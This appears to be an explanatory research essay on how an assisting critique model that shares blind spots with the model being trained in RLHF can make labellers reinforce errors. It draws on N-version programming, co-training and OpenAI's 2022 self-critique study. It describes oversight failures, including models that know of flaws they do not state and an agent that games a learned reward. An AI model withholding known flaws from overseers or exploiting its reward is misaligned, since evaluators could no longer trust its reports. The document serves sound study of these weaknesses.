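# Correlated blind spots between an assisting model and the model being trained

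## Machine help for human labellers and the argument about shared mistakes

A language model fresh from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions or answer truthfully. Developers rely on human judgement to shape its behaviour. For some tasks a program can check the output, such as a test suite for code, but for most requests no such program exists, so developers pay people, known as labellers or raters, to judge the outputs. Labellers often have help from another model, which may be a copy or close relative of the one they are judging. A helper this similar may overlook the same mistakes, and the labels would then reinforce those mistakes instead of correcting them.

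### How labels become behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt. A labeller rates each answer on a scale or picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices by giving every answer a number. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a labeller prefers answer *u* to answer *v* depends only on the difference between their numbers:

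$$P(u \succ v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(u) - r(v))}}$$

Finally, an optimisation procedure adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher numbers.

Using a reward model saves labour. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that the human no longer has to judge every output, because the reward model extends a limited set of judgements to outputs nobody has looked at. If some of those judgements are mistaken, the reward model extends the mistakes to those outputs too.

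The *trained model* learns from labels that people give to its outputs. The *assisting model* helps the labeller, and an *assisted label* is one that a person gives after seeing the assisting model's output.

### Why labellers get help, and what kind

RLHF assumes that people can tell good outputs from bad ones, which is harder when the outputs are long or technical. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second model points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can read those lines and quickly decide whether the flaw is real.

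A written criticism of this kind, or critique, is the best-studied form of help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) showed labellers a list of model-written critiques of a summary, which they could copy into their own comment box with one click and then edit. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes chapter summaries for people judging the summary of a book they have not read, and quotations with links for people checking facts. Other designs come closer to doing the labelling itself. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested lists of candidate answers and partly filled-in forms.

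These designs leave different amounts of work to the human. A suggested label gives the labeller a verdict, while a critique gives only a reason to doubt, which the labeller can reject. But a critic also affects the labeller when it finds no problems, because the labeller may conclude that there are none.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Labellers make plenty of mistakes without any machine help, and many of those mistakes do little harm. Suppose a careful labeller would prefer *u* to *v* with probability *p*, and a fraction ε of labels flips at random through misclicks or inattention. The recorded preference rate becomes

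$$p' = p + \varepsilon(1 - 2p)$$

which lies closer to one half than *p* does, but on the same side of it so long as ε is below one half. The signal is weaker and its direction survives. Collect enough labels and the reward model still ranks the two answers correctly.

Systematic error pushes many labels in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns tilts in judgement caused by a rater's condition, uses a shift in the preference rate from 0.50 to 0.53. By the formula above, that shift corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.12 between two answers that deserve the same reward. With 100 comparisons, sampling noise of about five percentage points hides the three-point tilt. With 10,000 comparisons, the noise falls to half a point and the reward model learns the tilt. Adding more data of the same kind therefore makes the model pick up the bias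 more reliably.

Optimisation then magnifies what the reward model has learned. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes this point about noisy preference labels generally. Training favours whatever the reward model scores highly, so a slight preference for length in the labels can become a strong tendency towards long outputs. Leike and colleagues reproduce an extreme case from Atari games, in which an agent trained against a fixed reward model earned more and more reward from it while its real game score collapsed.

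*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) considers reward models with separate parameters for each annotator, which could in principle absorb some systematic noise. Such a model identifies unusual raters by comparing them with the others. If one assisting model advises every labeller, this comparison can't reveal its omissions, because they affect everyone. Mistakes that used to differ from person to person become correlated, and no unaffected group remains for comparison.

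### The argument

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. The assisting model resembles the trained model: it shares a starting checkpoint, training data or design with it, or is simply a copy.
2. Because of this resemblance, the assisting model tends to miss what the trained model gets wrong.
3. The human leans on the assisting model, and so accepts a wrong answer more readily when the assisting model endorses it or raises no objection.
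4. The assisted labels therefore reward the error, and optimisation makes it more common.
5. Developers derive the next assisting model from the newly trained one, and it inherits the error.

An assisting model can cause this problem without deceiving anyone if it has a *blind spot*, meaning a kind of error that a model makes and also fails to recognise when shown it.

Researchers often deliberately make the assisting model similar to the model being trained. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write both the summaries and the critiques, reasoning that the critic would then know about any mistake the answering model "knows about". This is a sensible way to keep the trained model from exploiting gaps in its critic's knowledge, but it gives the critic no additional knowledge for finding mistakes that the answering model does not "know about".

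There is some evidence that similar models share oversights. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that the mistakes of different models grow more alike as the models become more capable. There is also evidence that labellers rely on the assistant. Shi and colleagues found that raters with help corrected the model's errors less often than raters without it. Still, a labeller who already knows that a claim is false can reject it regardless of the assistant's output. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed earlier, more hopeful experiments and concluded that human knowledge the models lacked had probably contributed to the good results. The argument is therefore strongest where labellers know least, which is also where developers have most reason to give them help.

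The inheritance premise is the weakest of the five, because an outside check, such as a software test or an expert's audit, can stop an error from passing into the next round of training. Without this premise, the argument still applies to a single bad round, but not to errors that persist across rounds.

### Three claims of different strength

People who share this worry sometimes mean different things by it. The *weaker claim* is that assistance removes a smaller fraction of shared errors (mistakes that both models make or accept) than of other errors. The *stronger claim* is that assisted labels contain more shared errors than unaided labels would. A third claim is that assistance raises the total number of wrong labels. Invented counts for a batch of 1,000 labels show how some of these claims can be true while others are false.

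| Situation | Shared errors left in the labels | Other errors left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Weaker claim holds, stronger claim fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Stronger claim holds, total still falls | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total rises as well | 30 | 15 | 45 |

The weaker claim needs only the first two premises. An assistant that seldom mentions shared errors will remove few of them, even if the human stays just as vigilant. The stronger claim also needs *over-reliance*, meaning that the human follows the assisting model when it is wrong and so does worse on those items than without it. The claim about totals needs the damage on shared errors to outweigh the gains everywhere else, which is unlikely if the assistant is any good.

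Even the weaker claim has consequences. In the second row of the table, the labels contain half as many errors as before, but shared errors make up three quarters of those that remain, up from half. These shared errors are likely to be systematic, so the reward model can learn them, and a similar assistant in the next round will tend to miss them again. A developer who watches only the overall error rate would see the improvement but not the larger proportion of shared errors.

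### Checking can be easier than producing

The main reply is that a model need not miss its own mistakes. Saunders and colleagues note that a model that understood the flaws in its answer might have avoided them, but that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. They illustrate this with a logic puzzle in which the solver must set a list of variables to true or false so that many conditions all hold. The critic only has to find one condition that fails, so a model can be poor at solving the puzzle but good at finding errors in a solution.

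Computer scientists know the same asymmetry from the classes P and NP, roughly the problems that are easy to solve and the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed in their programme that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They made an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging whether "yes" is correct amounts to answering the question, so evaluation is no easier unless the model must also explain its answer.

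Machine help benefits human labellers because a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the hope that a labeller who could not have found a bug can verify it once a critic has pointed it out. But the assisting model has to notice the bug first, and shared errors threaten that step. How to answer the argument about shared mistakes there depends on what caused the mistake.

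In one example from the summarisation work, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, although the text ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", so the setting is a video game. A model that can recognise the reference but left it out of its summary has a good chance of catching the omission when it checks. If it does not connect the name with the game, checking will not help, because it still lacks the knowledge it needed to write the summary correctly. The reply is therefore strong for slips but weak for false beliefs and gaps in knowledge. Saunders and colleagues also concede that for some questions, such as how to solve climate change, every useful piece of assistance may be about as hard to evaluate as the original answer.

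### What counts as an error when there is no answer key

It is harder to call a preference label "wrong" than a label on a logic puzzle because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too wordy. Leike describes the problem as yes-or-no classification without access to the truth, on tasks that may have no single clear answer.

Shah and colleagues offer a standard that can replace the answer key. The ideal feedback is what the human would give after understanding all of the model's reasons for its output and reflecting without limit, and a label is wrong when it differs from that. Nobody can observe this ideal feedback directly, but the standard still separates some cases. A labeller who prefers an answer because of a false statement in it has made a mistake that a fact check could show. A labeller who picks an answer only because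 it is longer, and would drop the preference on reflection, has also made a mistake, but a fact check would not find it. If two labellers still disagree after full reflection, neither has made a mistake.

Preference datasets mix careless labels with labels that reflect minority tastes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* flagged 125,334 of the 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference labels, as probable noise. A flag alone doesn't show which kind a label is.

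Judges can still share errors when there is no answer key, but those errors are harder to detect. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe a label that marks the longer of two responses as better. Two judges review the label in turn, and both approve it. Suppose each judge is right 80 per cent of the time and the label started at even odds. If the judges err independently, two approvals raise the probability that the label is correct to 94 per cent. If they share a bias towards length, so that the second verdict repeats the first, the probability stays at 80 per cent. The record shows two approvals either way, and for a preference label there may be no later test that reveals the difference.

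### From an open question to a stated worry

In a 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which each trained agent helps the human evaluate the next one. Someone judging a machine-written novel, for example, would get a plot summary and notes on the characters from agents trained on those smaller tasks. As the chain lengthens, the human does a smaller share of the evaluation and relies more on the agents, which "may share model parameters or even be copies". The paper left open whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next, and suggested that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for such mistakes, might reduce them.

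Four years later OpenAI, which was then building on this proposal, listed as one limitation that AI assistance could amplify "even subtle inconsistencies, biases, or vulnerabilities" in the assistant. Saunders and colleagues reported that model-written critiques helped labellers find about 50% more flaws. They warned that their measurements would be especially unreliable if labellers missed flaws systematically rather than independently.

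More recent work concentrates on the errors that models share. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) observe that schemes in which one model checks another assume the two fail differently, and that researchers almost never test this assumption. They call it *false agreement* when two models accept the same false claim. In their experiments they had both models judge a fixed set of claims, but they expect that errors may correlate more when one model judges text the other wrote, as an assisting model does in a labelling task.

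## How shared errors change assisted labels: a worked calculation

How often two models are wrong on the same item depends on how often each is wrong at all and on how far their mistakes coincide. Gorbett and colleagues worked this out for false agreement, and the same algebra covers any two errors scored yes or no. Write *p*₁ for the share of questions the trained model gets wrong, *p*₂ for the share on which the assisting model's verdict is wrong, and φ for the correlation between the two errors. Then

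$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. Two models that each err on a fifth of the questions, for unrelated reasons, will both err on 4% of them. The second term is the overlap beyond chance. If each model scores 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on a question it gets right, the standard deviation of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). By definition, φ is the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, so multiplying φ by *p*(1 − *p*) gives the covariance, which is the second term. The formula holds whatever causes the errors.

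The two error rates also limit the joint rate:

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both wrong}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

Two models cannot err together more often than the better one errs. Some shared errors are unavoidable only when the two error rates add up to more than 1. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, one model errs on 10% of items and the other on 5%. They err together on 0.5% of items if their errors are independent, and on 5% if the weaker model shares every error of the better one. The rate of shared errors can therefore differ tenfold with no change in either model's accuracy. Unequal error rates also keep φ, the correlation between the models' errors, from reaching 1. Its maximum in this example is about 0.69, so a correlation that looks moderate can mean that the weaker model makes every error the better one makes.

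### A batch of 1,000 questions

In an invented batch of 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, the trained model gets 200 wrong. The assisting model also gets 20% wrong. Because there are only two answers, the models agree whenever both are wrong, and the assistant endorses the error. When only the trained model is wrong, the assistant flags the error. The formula gives 40 endorsed errors at φ = 0, 120 at φ = 0.5 and all 200 at φ = 1.

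The labeller's catch rates are invented too. Without help, the labeller catches half of the trained model's errors and leaves 100 in the labels. With help, the labeller catches 90% of the errors that the assistant flags but only 35% of those it endorses, down from 50% because the labeller over-relies on the assistant.

| φ | Errors flagged | Errors endorsed | Endorsed errors left without help | Endorsed errors left with help | All errors left with help |
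|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 | 20 | 26 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 120 | 60 | 78 | 86 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 130 | 130 |

At φ = 0.5, assistance lowers the total number of errors from 100 to 86. But the errors the assistant endorses rise from 60 to 78, so the stronger claim holds, and their share of all errors rises from 60% to 91%. Even at φ = 0, where the mistakes are unrelated, endorsed errors rise from 20 to 26. Over-reliance alone causes the rise, and correlation determines how many errors it affects.

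If the assistant endorses *E* errors, the number left in the labels is

$$0.1\,(200 - E) + 0.65\,E = 20 + 0.55\,E$$

This reaches the unaided figure of 100 when *E* is about 145, which corresponds to φ ≈ 0.66. Above that point, the labeller would do better alone. Using one of their methods, Gorbett and colleagues measured much lower correlations, 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but only on fixed claims.

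Accuracy gives some further protection. An assistant that is wrong on fewer than 145 questions cannot endorse 145 errors, whatever φ is, so it cannot push the total above 100. But it can still make the shared errors more common. Suppose it errs on 10% of the questions and the trained model shares every one of those errors. The labels then keep 75 errors, of which the assistant endorsed 65, whereas an unaided labeller would have left only 50 such errors.

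### Over-reliance and false alarms

If the labeller stays as alert as before and still catches 50% of the endorsed errors, the labels keep 20 + 0.4*E* errors, which is 36 at φ = 0, 68 at φ = 0.5 and 100 at φ = 1. Assistance never adds errors in this version, and at φ = 1 it leaves the number unchanged. The stronger claim therefore fails and the weaker one holds, because assistance removes none of the endorsed errors but four fifths of the flagged errors that an unaided labeller would have left. Endorsed errors still become a larger share of the total, at 60 of the remaining 68 when φ = 0.5. If the labeller instead catches only 20% of endorsed errors, the break-even point falls to φ ≈ 0.46.

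The example ignores false alarms, which makes the assistant look better than it is. Any of its 200 mistakes that don't coincide with the trained model's errors fall on right answers. There are 160 of these at φ = 0, 80 at φ = 0.5 and none at φ = 1. If the labeller gives in to one false alarm in ten, and an unaided labeller never rejects a right answer, the totals of wrong labels become 58, 94 and 130, and the break-even φ drops to about 0.58. An assistant with unrelated mistakes therefore causes some wrong labels that a copy of the trained model wouldn't, but these are new mistakes and don't reward what the trained model already gets wrong.

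### Why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

Copying is one source of correlation, but systems that weren't copied also fail together. Software engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote selects the output. The usual reliability calculation for such a system assumes that the programs fail independently.

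Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams do not guarantee this. Imagine the whole population of programs that teams might write, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. Draw two programs at random. On any given input they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

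$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(x)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where *p* is the average of θ(*x*), the ordinary failure rate. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, a failure by one program is evidence that the input was a hard one, which makes failure by the other more likely. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is equally likely to be either, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so 26% of the time and not 25%.

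The effect is much larger when difficulty is very uneven. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 questions are easy, with θ = 0.05, and 200 are hard, with θ = 0.8. Each model errs on 20% overall, as in the invented batch. Two models drawn at random will on average both err on 2 of the easy questions and 128 of the hard ones, for a total of 130 shared errors, compared with 40 if their errors were independent. With equal error rates, φ equals Var(θ)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), here 0.09/0.16 or about 0.56. This is a little below the break-even point, even though neither model is a copy of the other.

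In the limiting case, the two models are copies. If the population is a single model that always answers a given question the same way, θ(*x*) is either 0 or 1 on every question, its variance takes its largest possible value, and φ is 1. For closely related models, φ should fall between 1 and its value for two unrelated models. For preference labels, a pair of answers in which the worse one is longer could act as a hard question, if most models favour longer answers.

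Low failure rates do not make failures independent. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote of five programs cuts failures about a hundredfold. If failures were independent, the vote would cut them more than a hundred-thousandfold. On any input where more than half the population fails, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

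Difficulty also complicates the worked example, because a question that is hard for both models may be hard for the human too. With φ still at 0.5, an unaided labeller might catch 35% of the 120 errors that the assistant would endorse and 72.5% of the other 80, which is still 100 of the 200 errors. If the labeller also catches 35% of the endorsed errors with help, then help has not changed the catch rate on those errors and there is no over-reliance. Yet the catch rates with help are the same as those used to calculate the table.

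Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, raised this problem for people who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. Readers may tend to fail on the same X-rays as the software because they rely on it, or because those X-rays are hard for both. Separating these explanations requires comparing readings of the same X-rays with and without the software. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, made this comparison. Readers with the software found fewer cancers than a different group of readers without it, especially among cancers the software had failed to mark.

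Strigini and colleagues also worked through an example with made-up but realistic figures, in which readers miss 18.9% of cancers. Making the software ten times more reliable on the easy cases, which are 90% of the total, lowers this only to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on easy cases when the software fails. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowers it to 17.1%. An assistant's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to its value, which depends on whether it is right on the cases where the human needs help. When the two checkers are of different kinds, as here, a covariance replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The covariance can be negative if the cases that are hard for one checker are easy for the other.

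### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested independence directly. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common test would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the 241 values each produced per case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

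Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently (a figure implied by the reported test statistic, *z* = 100.51). Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some of the shared faults were subtle reasoning mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the common faults. Attending the same university did not explain them either, since the common faults in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Even the program by the most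 experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and tests catch one-off slips but miss common misconceptions. If so, checking raises the share of common faults among those that remain, much as assistance does in the worked example.

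They confined their conclusion to this one small program, and they rejected the reliability calculations that assume independence, not the method itself. Fifteen years later, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) came to a similar view of the field in *Modeling software design diversity*: separately written versions improve reliability, but nobody can calculate how much by assuming that they fail independently.

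Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, reran the experiment with coding agents from several developers in place of the students and found the same pattern. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. The most widespread fault was again geometric. Programs by different agents, in different programming languages, used the circle through three points where the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

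Majority votes of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and outvoting it explains much of that gain. The worst trios still failed on 419 cases because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each.

This gets worse when the models are closely related. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems and compared the benefit of voting with the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of that expected benefit overall, but only 27% when the same model had written all three. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Different models evidently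 fail on many of the same inputs, and programs from the same model share even more failures.

### When two learners can label for each other

Assisted labels are training data, so it also matters whether a model can learn the errors left in them. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, found a condition under which one imperfect learner can usefully supply labels to another. In their setup, each example has two *views*, and either view would be sufficient to classify it, given enough labelled data. For a web page, one view might be the words on the page and the other the words in links to it. A separate classifier learns from each view, then labels the new examples it is most confident about and adds them to a shared training set.

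The condition is that the two views, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are independent given the true label *y*:

$$P(x_1 \mid x_2, y) = P(x_1 \mid y)$$

Among course home pages, for instance, the words on a page must not help to predict the words in the links to it.

The proof depends on how one learner's mistakes relate to the other's view. The first classifier labels each example from *x*₁ alone. Given the true label, its mistakes are independent of *x*₂, so they act as random label flips for a learner that uses only *x*₂. A fraction α of the true positives and a fraction β of the true negatives get the wrong label. As long as α + β is below 1, which requires only that the first classifier's labels carry some information about the truth, a learner that tolerates random noise will recover the right rule. Under these conditions, a weak initial classifier and enough unlabelled data can produce any desired accuracy.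 The first classifier's errors average out in the same way as errors in careless human labels.

If the condition fails, the mistakes can follow a pattern in *x*₂, and the second learner can learn that pattern, as a reward model learns a systematic bias. Blum and Mitchell note that in the extreme case where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are identical, the unlabelled examples may give no useful information.

In Blum and Mitchell's test, with 12 labelled web pages and several hundred unlabelled ones, co-training cut the error rate of the two classifiers combined from 11.1% to 5.0%. They tested only one data set, and they conceded that their theorem itself made exact independence look implausible. Theorists have since relaxed the independence requirement. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) covers a weaker condition called expansion, roughly that labels settled in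 one view keep reaching new examples through the other. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) extends Blum and Mitchell's guarantees to views that depend on each other. Two identical views also fail the expansion condition, because neither reaches an example that the other has not.

An assisting model that reads the same prompt and the same answer as the trained model has no second view in this sense. The two models differ only in their training, and if one is a copy of the other, they don't differ even in that. A test run or a retrieved document can supply evidence that the trained model did not use, and errors in that evidence are less likely to match the model's own. When the label is a preference between two essays, the labeller's own reading may be the only such evidence, and it is most useful if the labeller finishes it before seeing the assistant's verdict.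 Strigini and colleagues saw the same advantage in having X-ray readers examine the films before looking at the software's marks, though they doubted that readers would always keep to that order.

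## OpenAI's 2022 study of models that critique their own summaries

Saunders and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether a model can give labellers usable criticism of its own work. The study predates ChatGPT and used models that are weak by current standards, so its numbers are out of date. OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), presents the study as a proof of concept on a task that takes a person only about ten minutes.

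The task was topic-based summarisation, in which the model reads a short story, an encyclopedia entry or a news article and summarises one aspect of it, such as the setting. The researchers collected more than 6,000 such questions with summaries. They trained a single model to imitate human examples of writing summaries, saying whether a summary has flaws, writing critiques, and judging whether a critique is valid and helpful. Because one network did all of this, the critic and the summariser had the same knowledge. The researchers repeated the training with five pretrained models of different ability.

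### What labellers found with help

Each question in the main experiment came with three summaries. The best model wrote one, a person wrote an honest one, and the same person wrote a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Labellers listed every flaw they could find, with some working unaided and others first seeing up to eight critiques from the best model. The same model therefore wrote both the model-written summaries and the critiques of them.

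Labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. Unaided labellers found flaws in 54% of the model's own summaries, while assisted labellers found flaws in 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and omissions were the most common kind, but assisted labellers also found more major flaws. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

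This result shows that the model could detect at least some flaws in its own summaries. But the count of flaws leaves out any that both the labeller and the critic overlooked, so it can't show what fraction of the model's errors the critic missed. The count can also rise because labellers accept bad critiques.

The misleading summaries address the second problem, because their writers had recorded the intended flaw. Unaided labellers found it 27% of the time and assisted labellers 45%. The writers judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, against 73% of the unaided labellers', so the labellers had not simply become credulous. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a commentary by a former colleague of the team, considers this the cleanest test in the study. In an example it gives, a misleading summary states that soldiers took a girl's mother, and the critique correctly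 points out that they took her father.

This test is weak evidence about shared errors because people invented the flaws, and there is no reason to expect those flaws to match the model's own blind spots. It shows that the critic can catch mistakes in text it did not write, and that labellers with its help still missed more than half of them.

The researchers first tried a design closer to preference labelling, in which people compared answers with the help of critiques. They treated the combined verdict of five unaided people as correct. Human-written critiques made a single labeller significantly more accurate, while the gain from model-written critiques was small and within the noise. They dropped this design because it needed too much labelling to show an effect.

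The critic had also learned from critiques written by the same pool of labellers it was helping. Saunders and colleagues described this as using the model to make the labellers more careful, and thought the model was unlikely to write a critique that none of them would have written. If the whole pool overlooked some kind of flaw, the critic's training data contained no critiques pointing it out.

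### Larger models and their harder-to-fault answers

Labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in more than 30% of the best models' summaries. The flaws in the better models' summaries were also harder to critique. Yet when labellers had found a flaw, larger models were more likely to write a helpful critique of their own summary, so their ability to critique had improved faster than their summaries had become harder to critique.

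This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, in which a better model's errors are harder for a copy of it to detect. But Saunders and colleagues found less consistent results on other tasks, and they did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, which they had not used. Even the best model's critiques were helpful much less often than human ones.

### Generating, discriminating and critiquing on one scale

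The study also compared three abilities of the same model: generating answers (G), discriminating between good and bad answers with a yes-or-no judgement (D), and critiquing answers in words (C). It measured them on one scale using *best-of-N selection*, in which the model writes N answers to a question and some method picks one. With N = 2, the procedure is as follows.

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
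2. For G, the score is the average quality of an answer, with no selection.
3. For D, the researchers keep the answer that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
4. For C, the model writes a critique of each answer, a human judges how valid and severe each critique is, and the researchers keep the answer that comes off better.

One measure of quality is how often the selected answer beats one picked at random from the same two. Without selection, this rate is 0.5 by definition. Perfect selection scores 0.75, because half the time the random pick is the selected answer itself, which counts as half a win, and half the time it is the worse answer, which counts as a full win.

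The GD gap is D's score minus G's. If it is positive, the model can distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. A positive GC gap means that the model's critiques help a human distinguish them, which is what a labeller needs. The CD gap is D's score minus C's. If it is positive, the yes-or-no judgement selects better answers than the critiques do, so it contains information that is missing from the critiques.

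Humans judged both the critiques and the final answers for the summarization task. The researchers also used four synthetic tasks, in which a hand-written program (an oracle) provided the ground truth. The GD and GC gaps were positive wherever the model could do the task at all, while the CD gap varied.

| Task | What a valid critique had to name | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summaries | Any real flaw | Positive |
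| Logic puzzle (3-SAT) | A condition that fails | Positive |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Sorting words alphabetically | A missing or extra word, or a misplaced pair | Negative |
| Reading-comprehension questions (RACE) | A wrongly answered question and the right answer | Negative |

The negative gaps probably come from the way C was scored. A model that is unsure which digit is wrong can name one anyway, and the oracle then checks that guess, but it does not check the yes-or-no judgement. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the critiques would do worse than the yes-or-no judgements if the model had to judge the critiques' validity itself, but they did not test this on the synthetic tasks.

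On summaries, the positive gap stayed about the same size from the smallest model to the largest. Giving the human eight critiques of each answer raised C, but it remained below D. A separate test used pairs of honest and misleading summaries, so the right choice did not depend on what labellers noticed. The model's yes-or-no judgement again picked the honest summary more often than its rating of its own best critique did, however many critiques it could choose from.

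The researchers concluded from these results that models have relevant knowledge which they do not put into critiques. OpenAI described this as problems that models "can't or don't articulate". The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim because, as the researchers pointed out, a model making the yes-or-no judgement might be picking up on a labeller's writing style, having learned that this labeller's summaries tend to be poor. It would then pick better answers without detecting any particular flaw that a critique could report.

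Best-of-N selection also doesn't measure whether a model can recognise errors that it makes every time. Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right on half its attempts. A single attempt scores 70 on average. Perfect selection between two attempts scores 75 on average, because at least one attempt succeeds on 15 of the 20 variable questions. The 20 questions that the model always gets wrong add nothing to either score, whether or not it can recognise the errors. Yet these consistent errors are the most likely to survive from one round of training to the next. The helpfulness ratings for self-critiques do cover them, if a labeller or an oracle can see them.

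### Three ways for a model to miss an error

Comparing D with C can separate missed errors into three kinds. Here, "known" and "believed" refer only to the model's yes-or-no judgement of the answer.

| Kind of missed error | Yes-or-no judgement | Critique | What the study shows of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not known | Accepts the answer | Names no real flaw | A failure, but only if a human or oracle sees the flaw |
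| Known but not stated | Flags the answer | Names no real flaw | Pushes the CD gap up |
| Stated but not believed | Accepts the answer | Names a real flaw | A success for the critique; pushes the CD gap down |

An error is a full blind spot only if the model fails to recognise it. On the synthetic tasks, the oracle catches every such error. On summaries, an error that the labellers also miss counts as correct, and the model may even learn from their labels to approve it. The study's main task, summarisation, therefore can't measure these shared errors, which matter most for the argument.

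A flaw that is *known but not stated* differs in principle from one the model doesn't know about, because better training or prompting might bring the knowledge out. The two cases look the same to a labeller who sees only critiques, since neither produces an objection. A later test called Self-Correction Bench examines whether a model that fails to report its mistake is unable to detect it or doesn't check for it.

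One of the study's random samples is an example of *stated but not believed*. Asked what was strange about a story, the model answered only that it was about a world with an eighth day. When asked for a yes-or-no judgement, it put the chance of a flaw in this answer at 36%. The experiment required a critique anyway, so the model objected that the answer should mention that not everyone lives in all eight days. A labeller accepted this critique. The model's separate rating of the critique was higher, at 79%, so what it "believes" depends on how one asks. A human who checks each critique can use such objections, but an automatic pipeline that requests critiques only when the model suspects a flaw would never generate them.

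The last two kinds of error push the CD gap in opposite directions, so a model may have many of both and still have a gap near zero. A gap near zero therefore does not show that a model states everything it knows.

### Measurements on later models

Later researchers have mostly compared two of the three abilities at a time, and they still find gaps between them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that even a model's yes-or-no judgements don't reveal. They asked three small open models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the model's own probabilities did, including the probability it gave to "true" when asked to verify an answer. The relative gap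 averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

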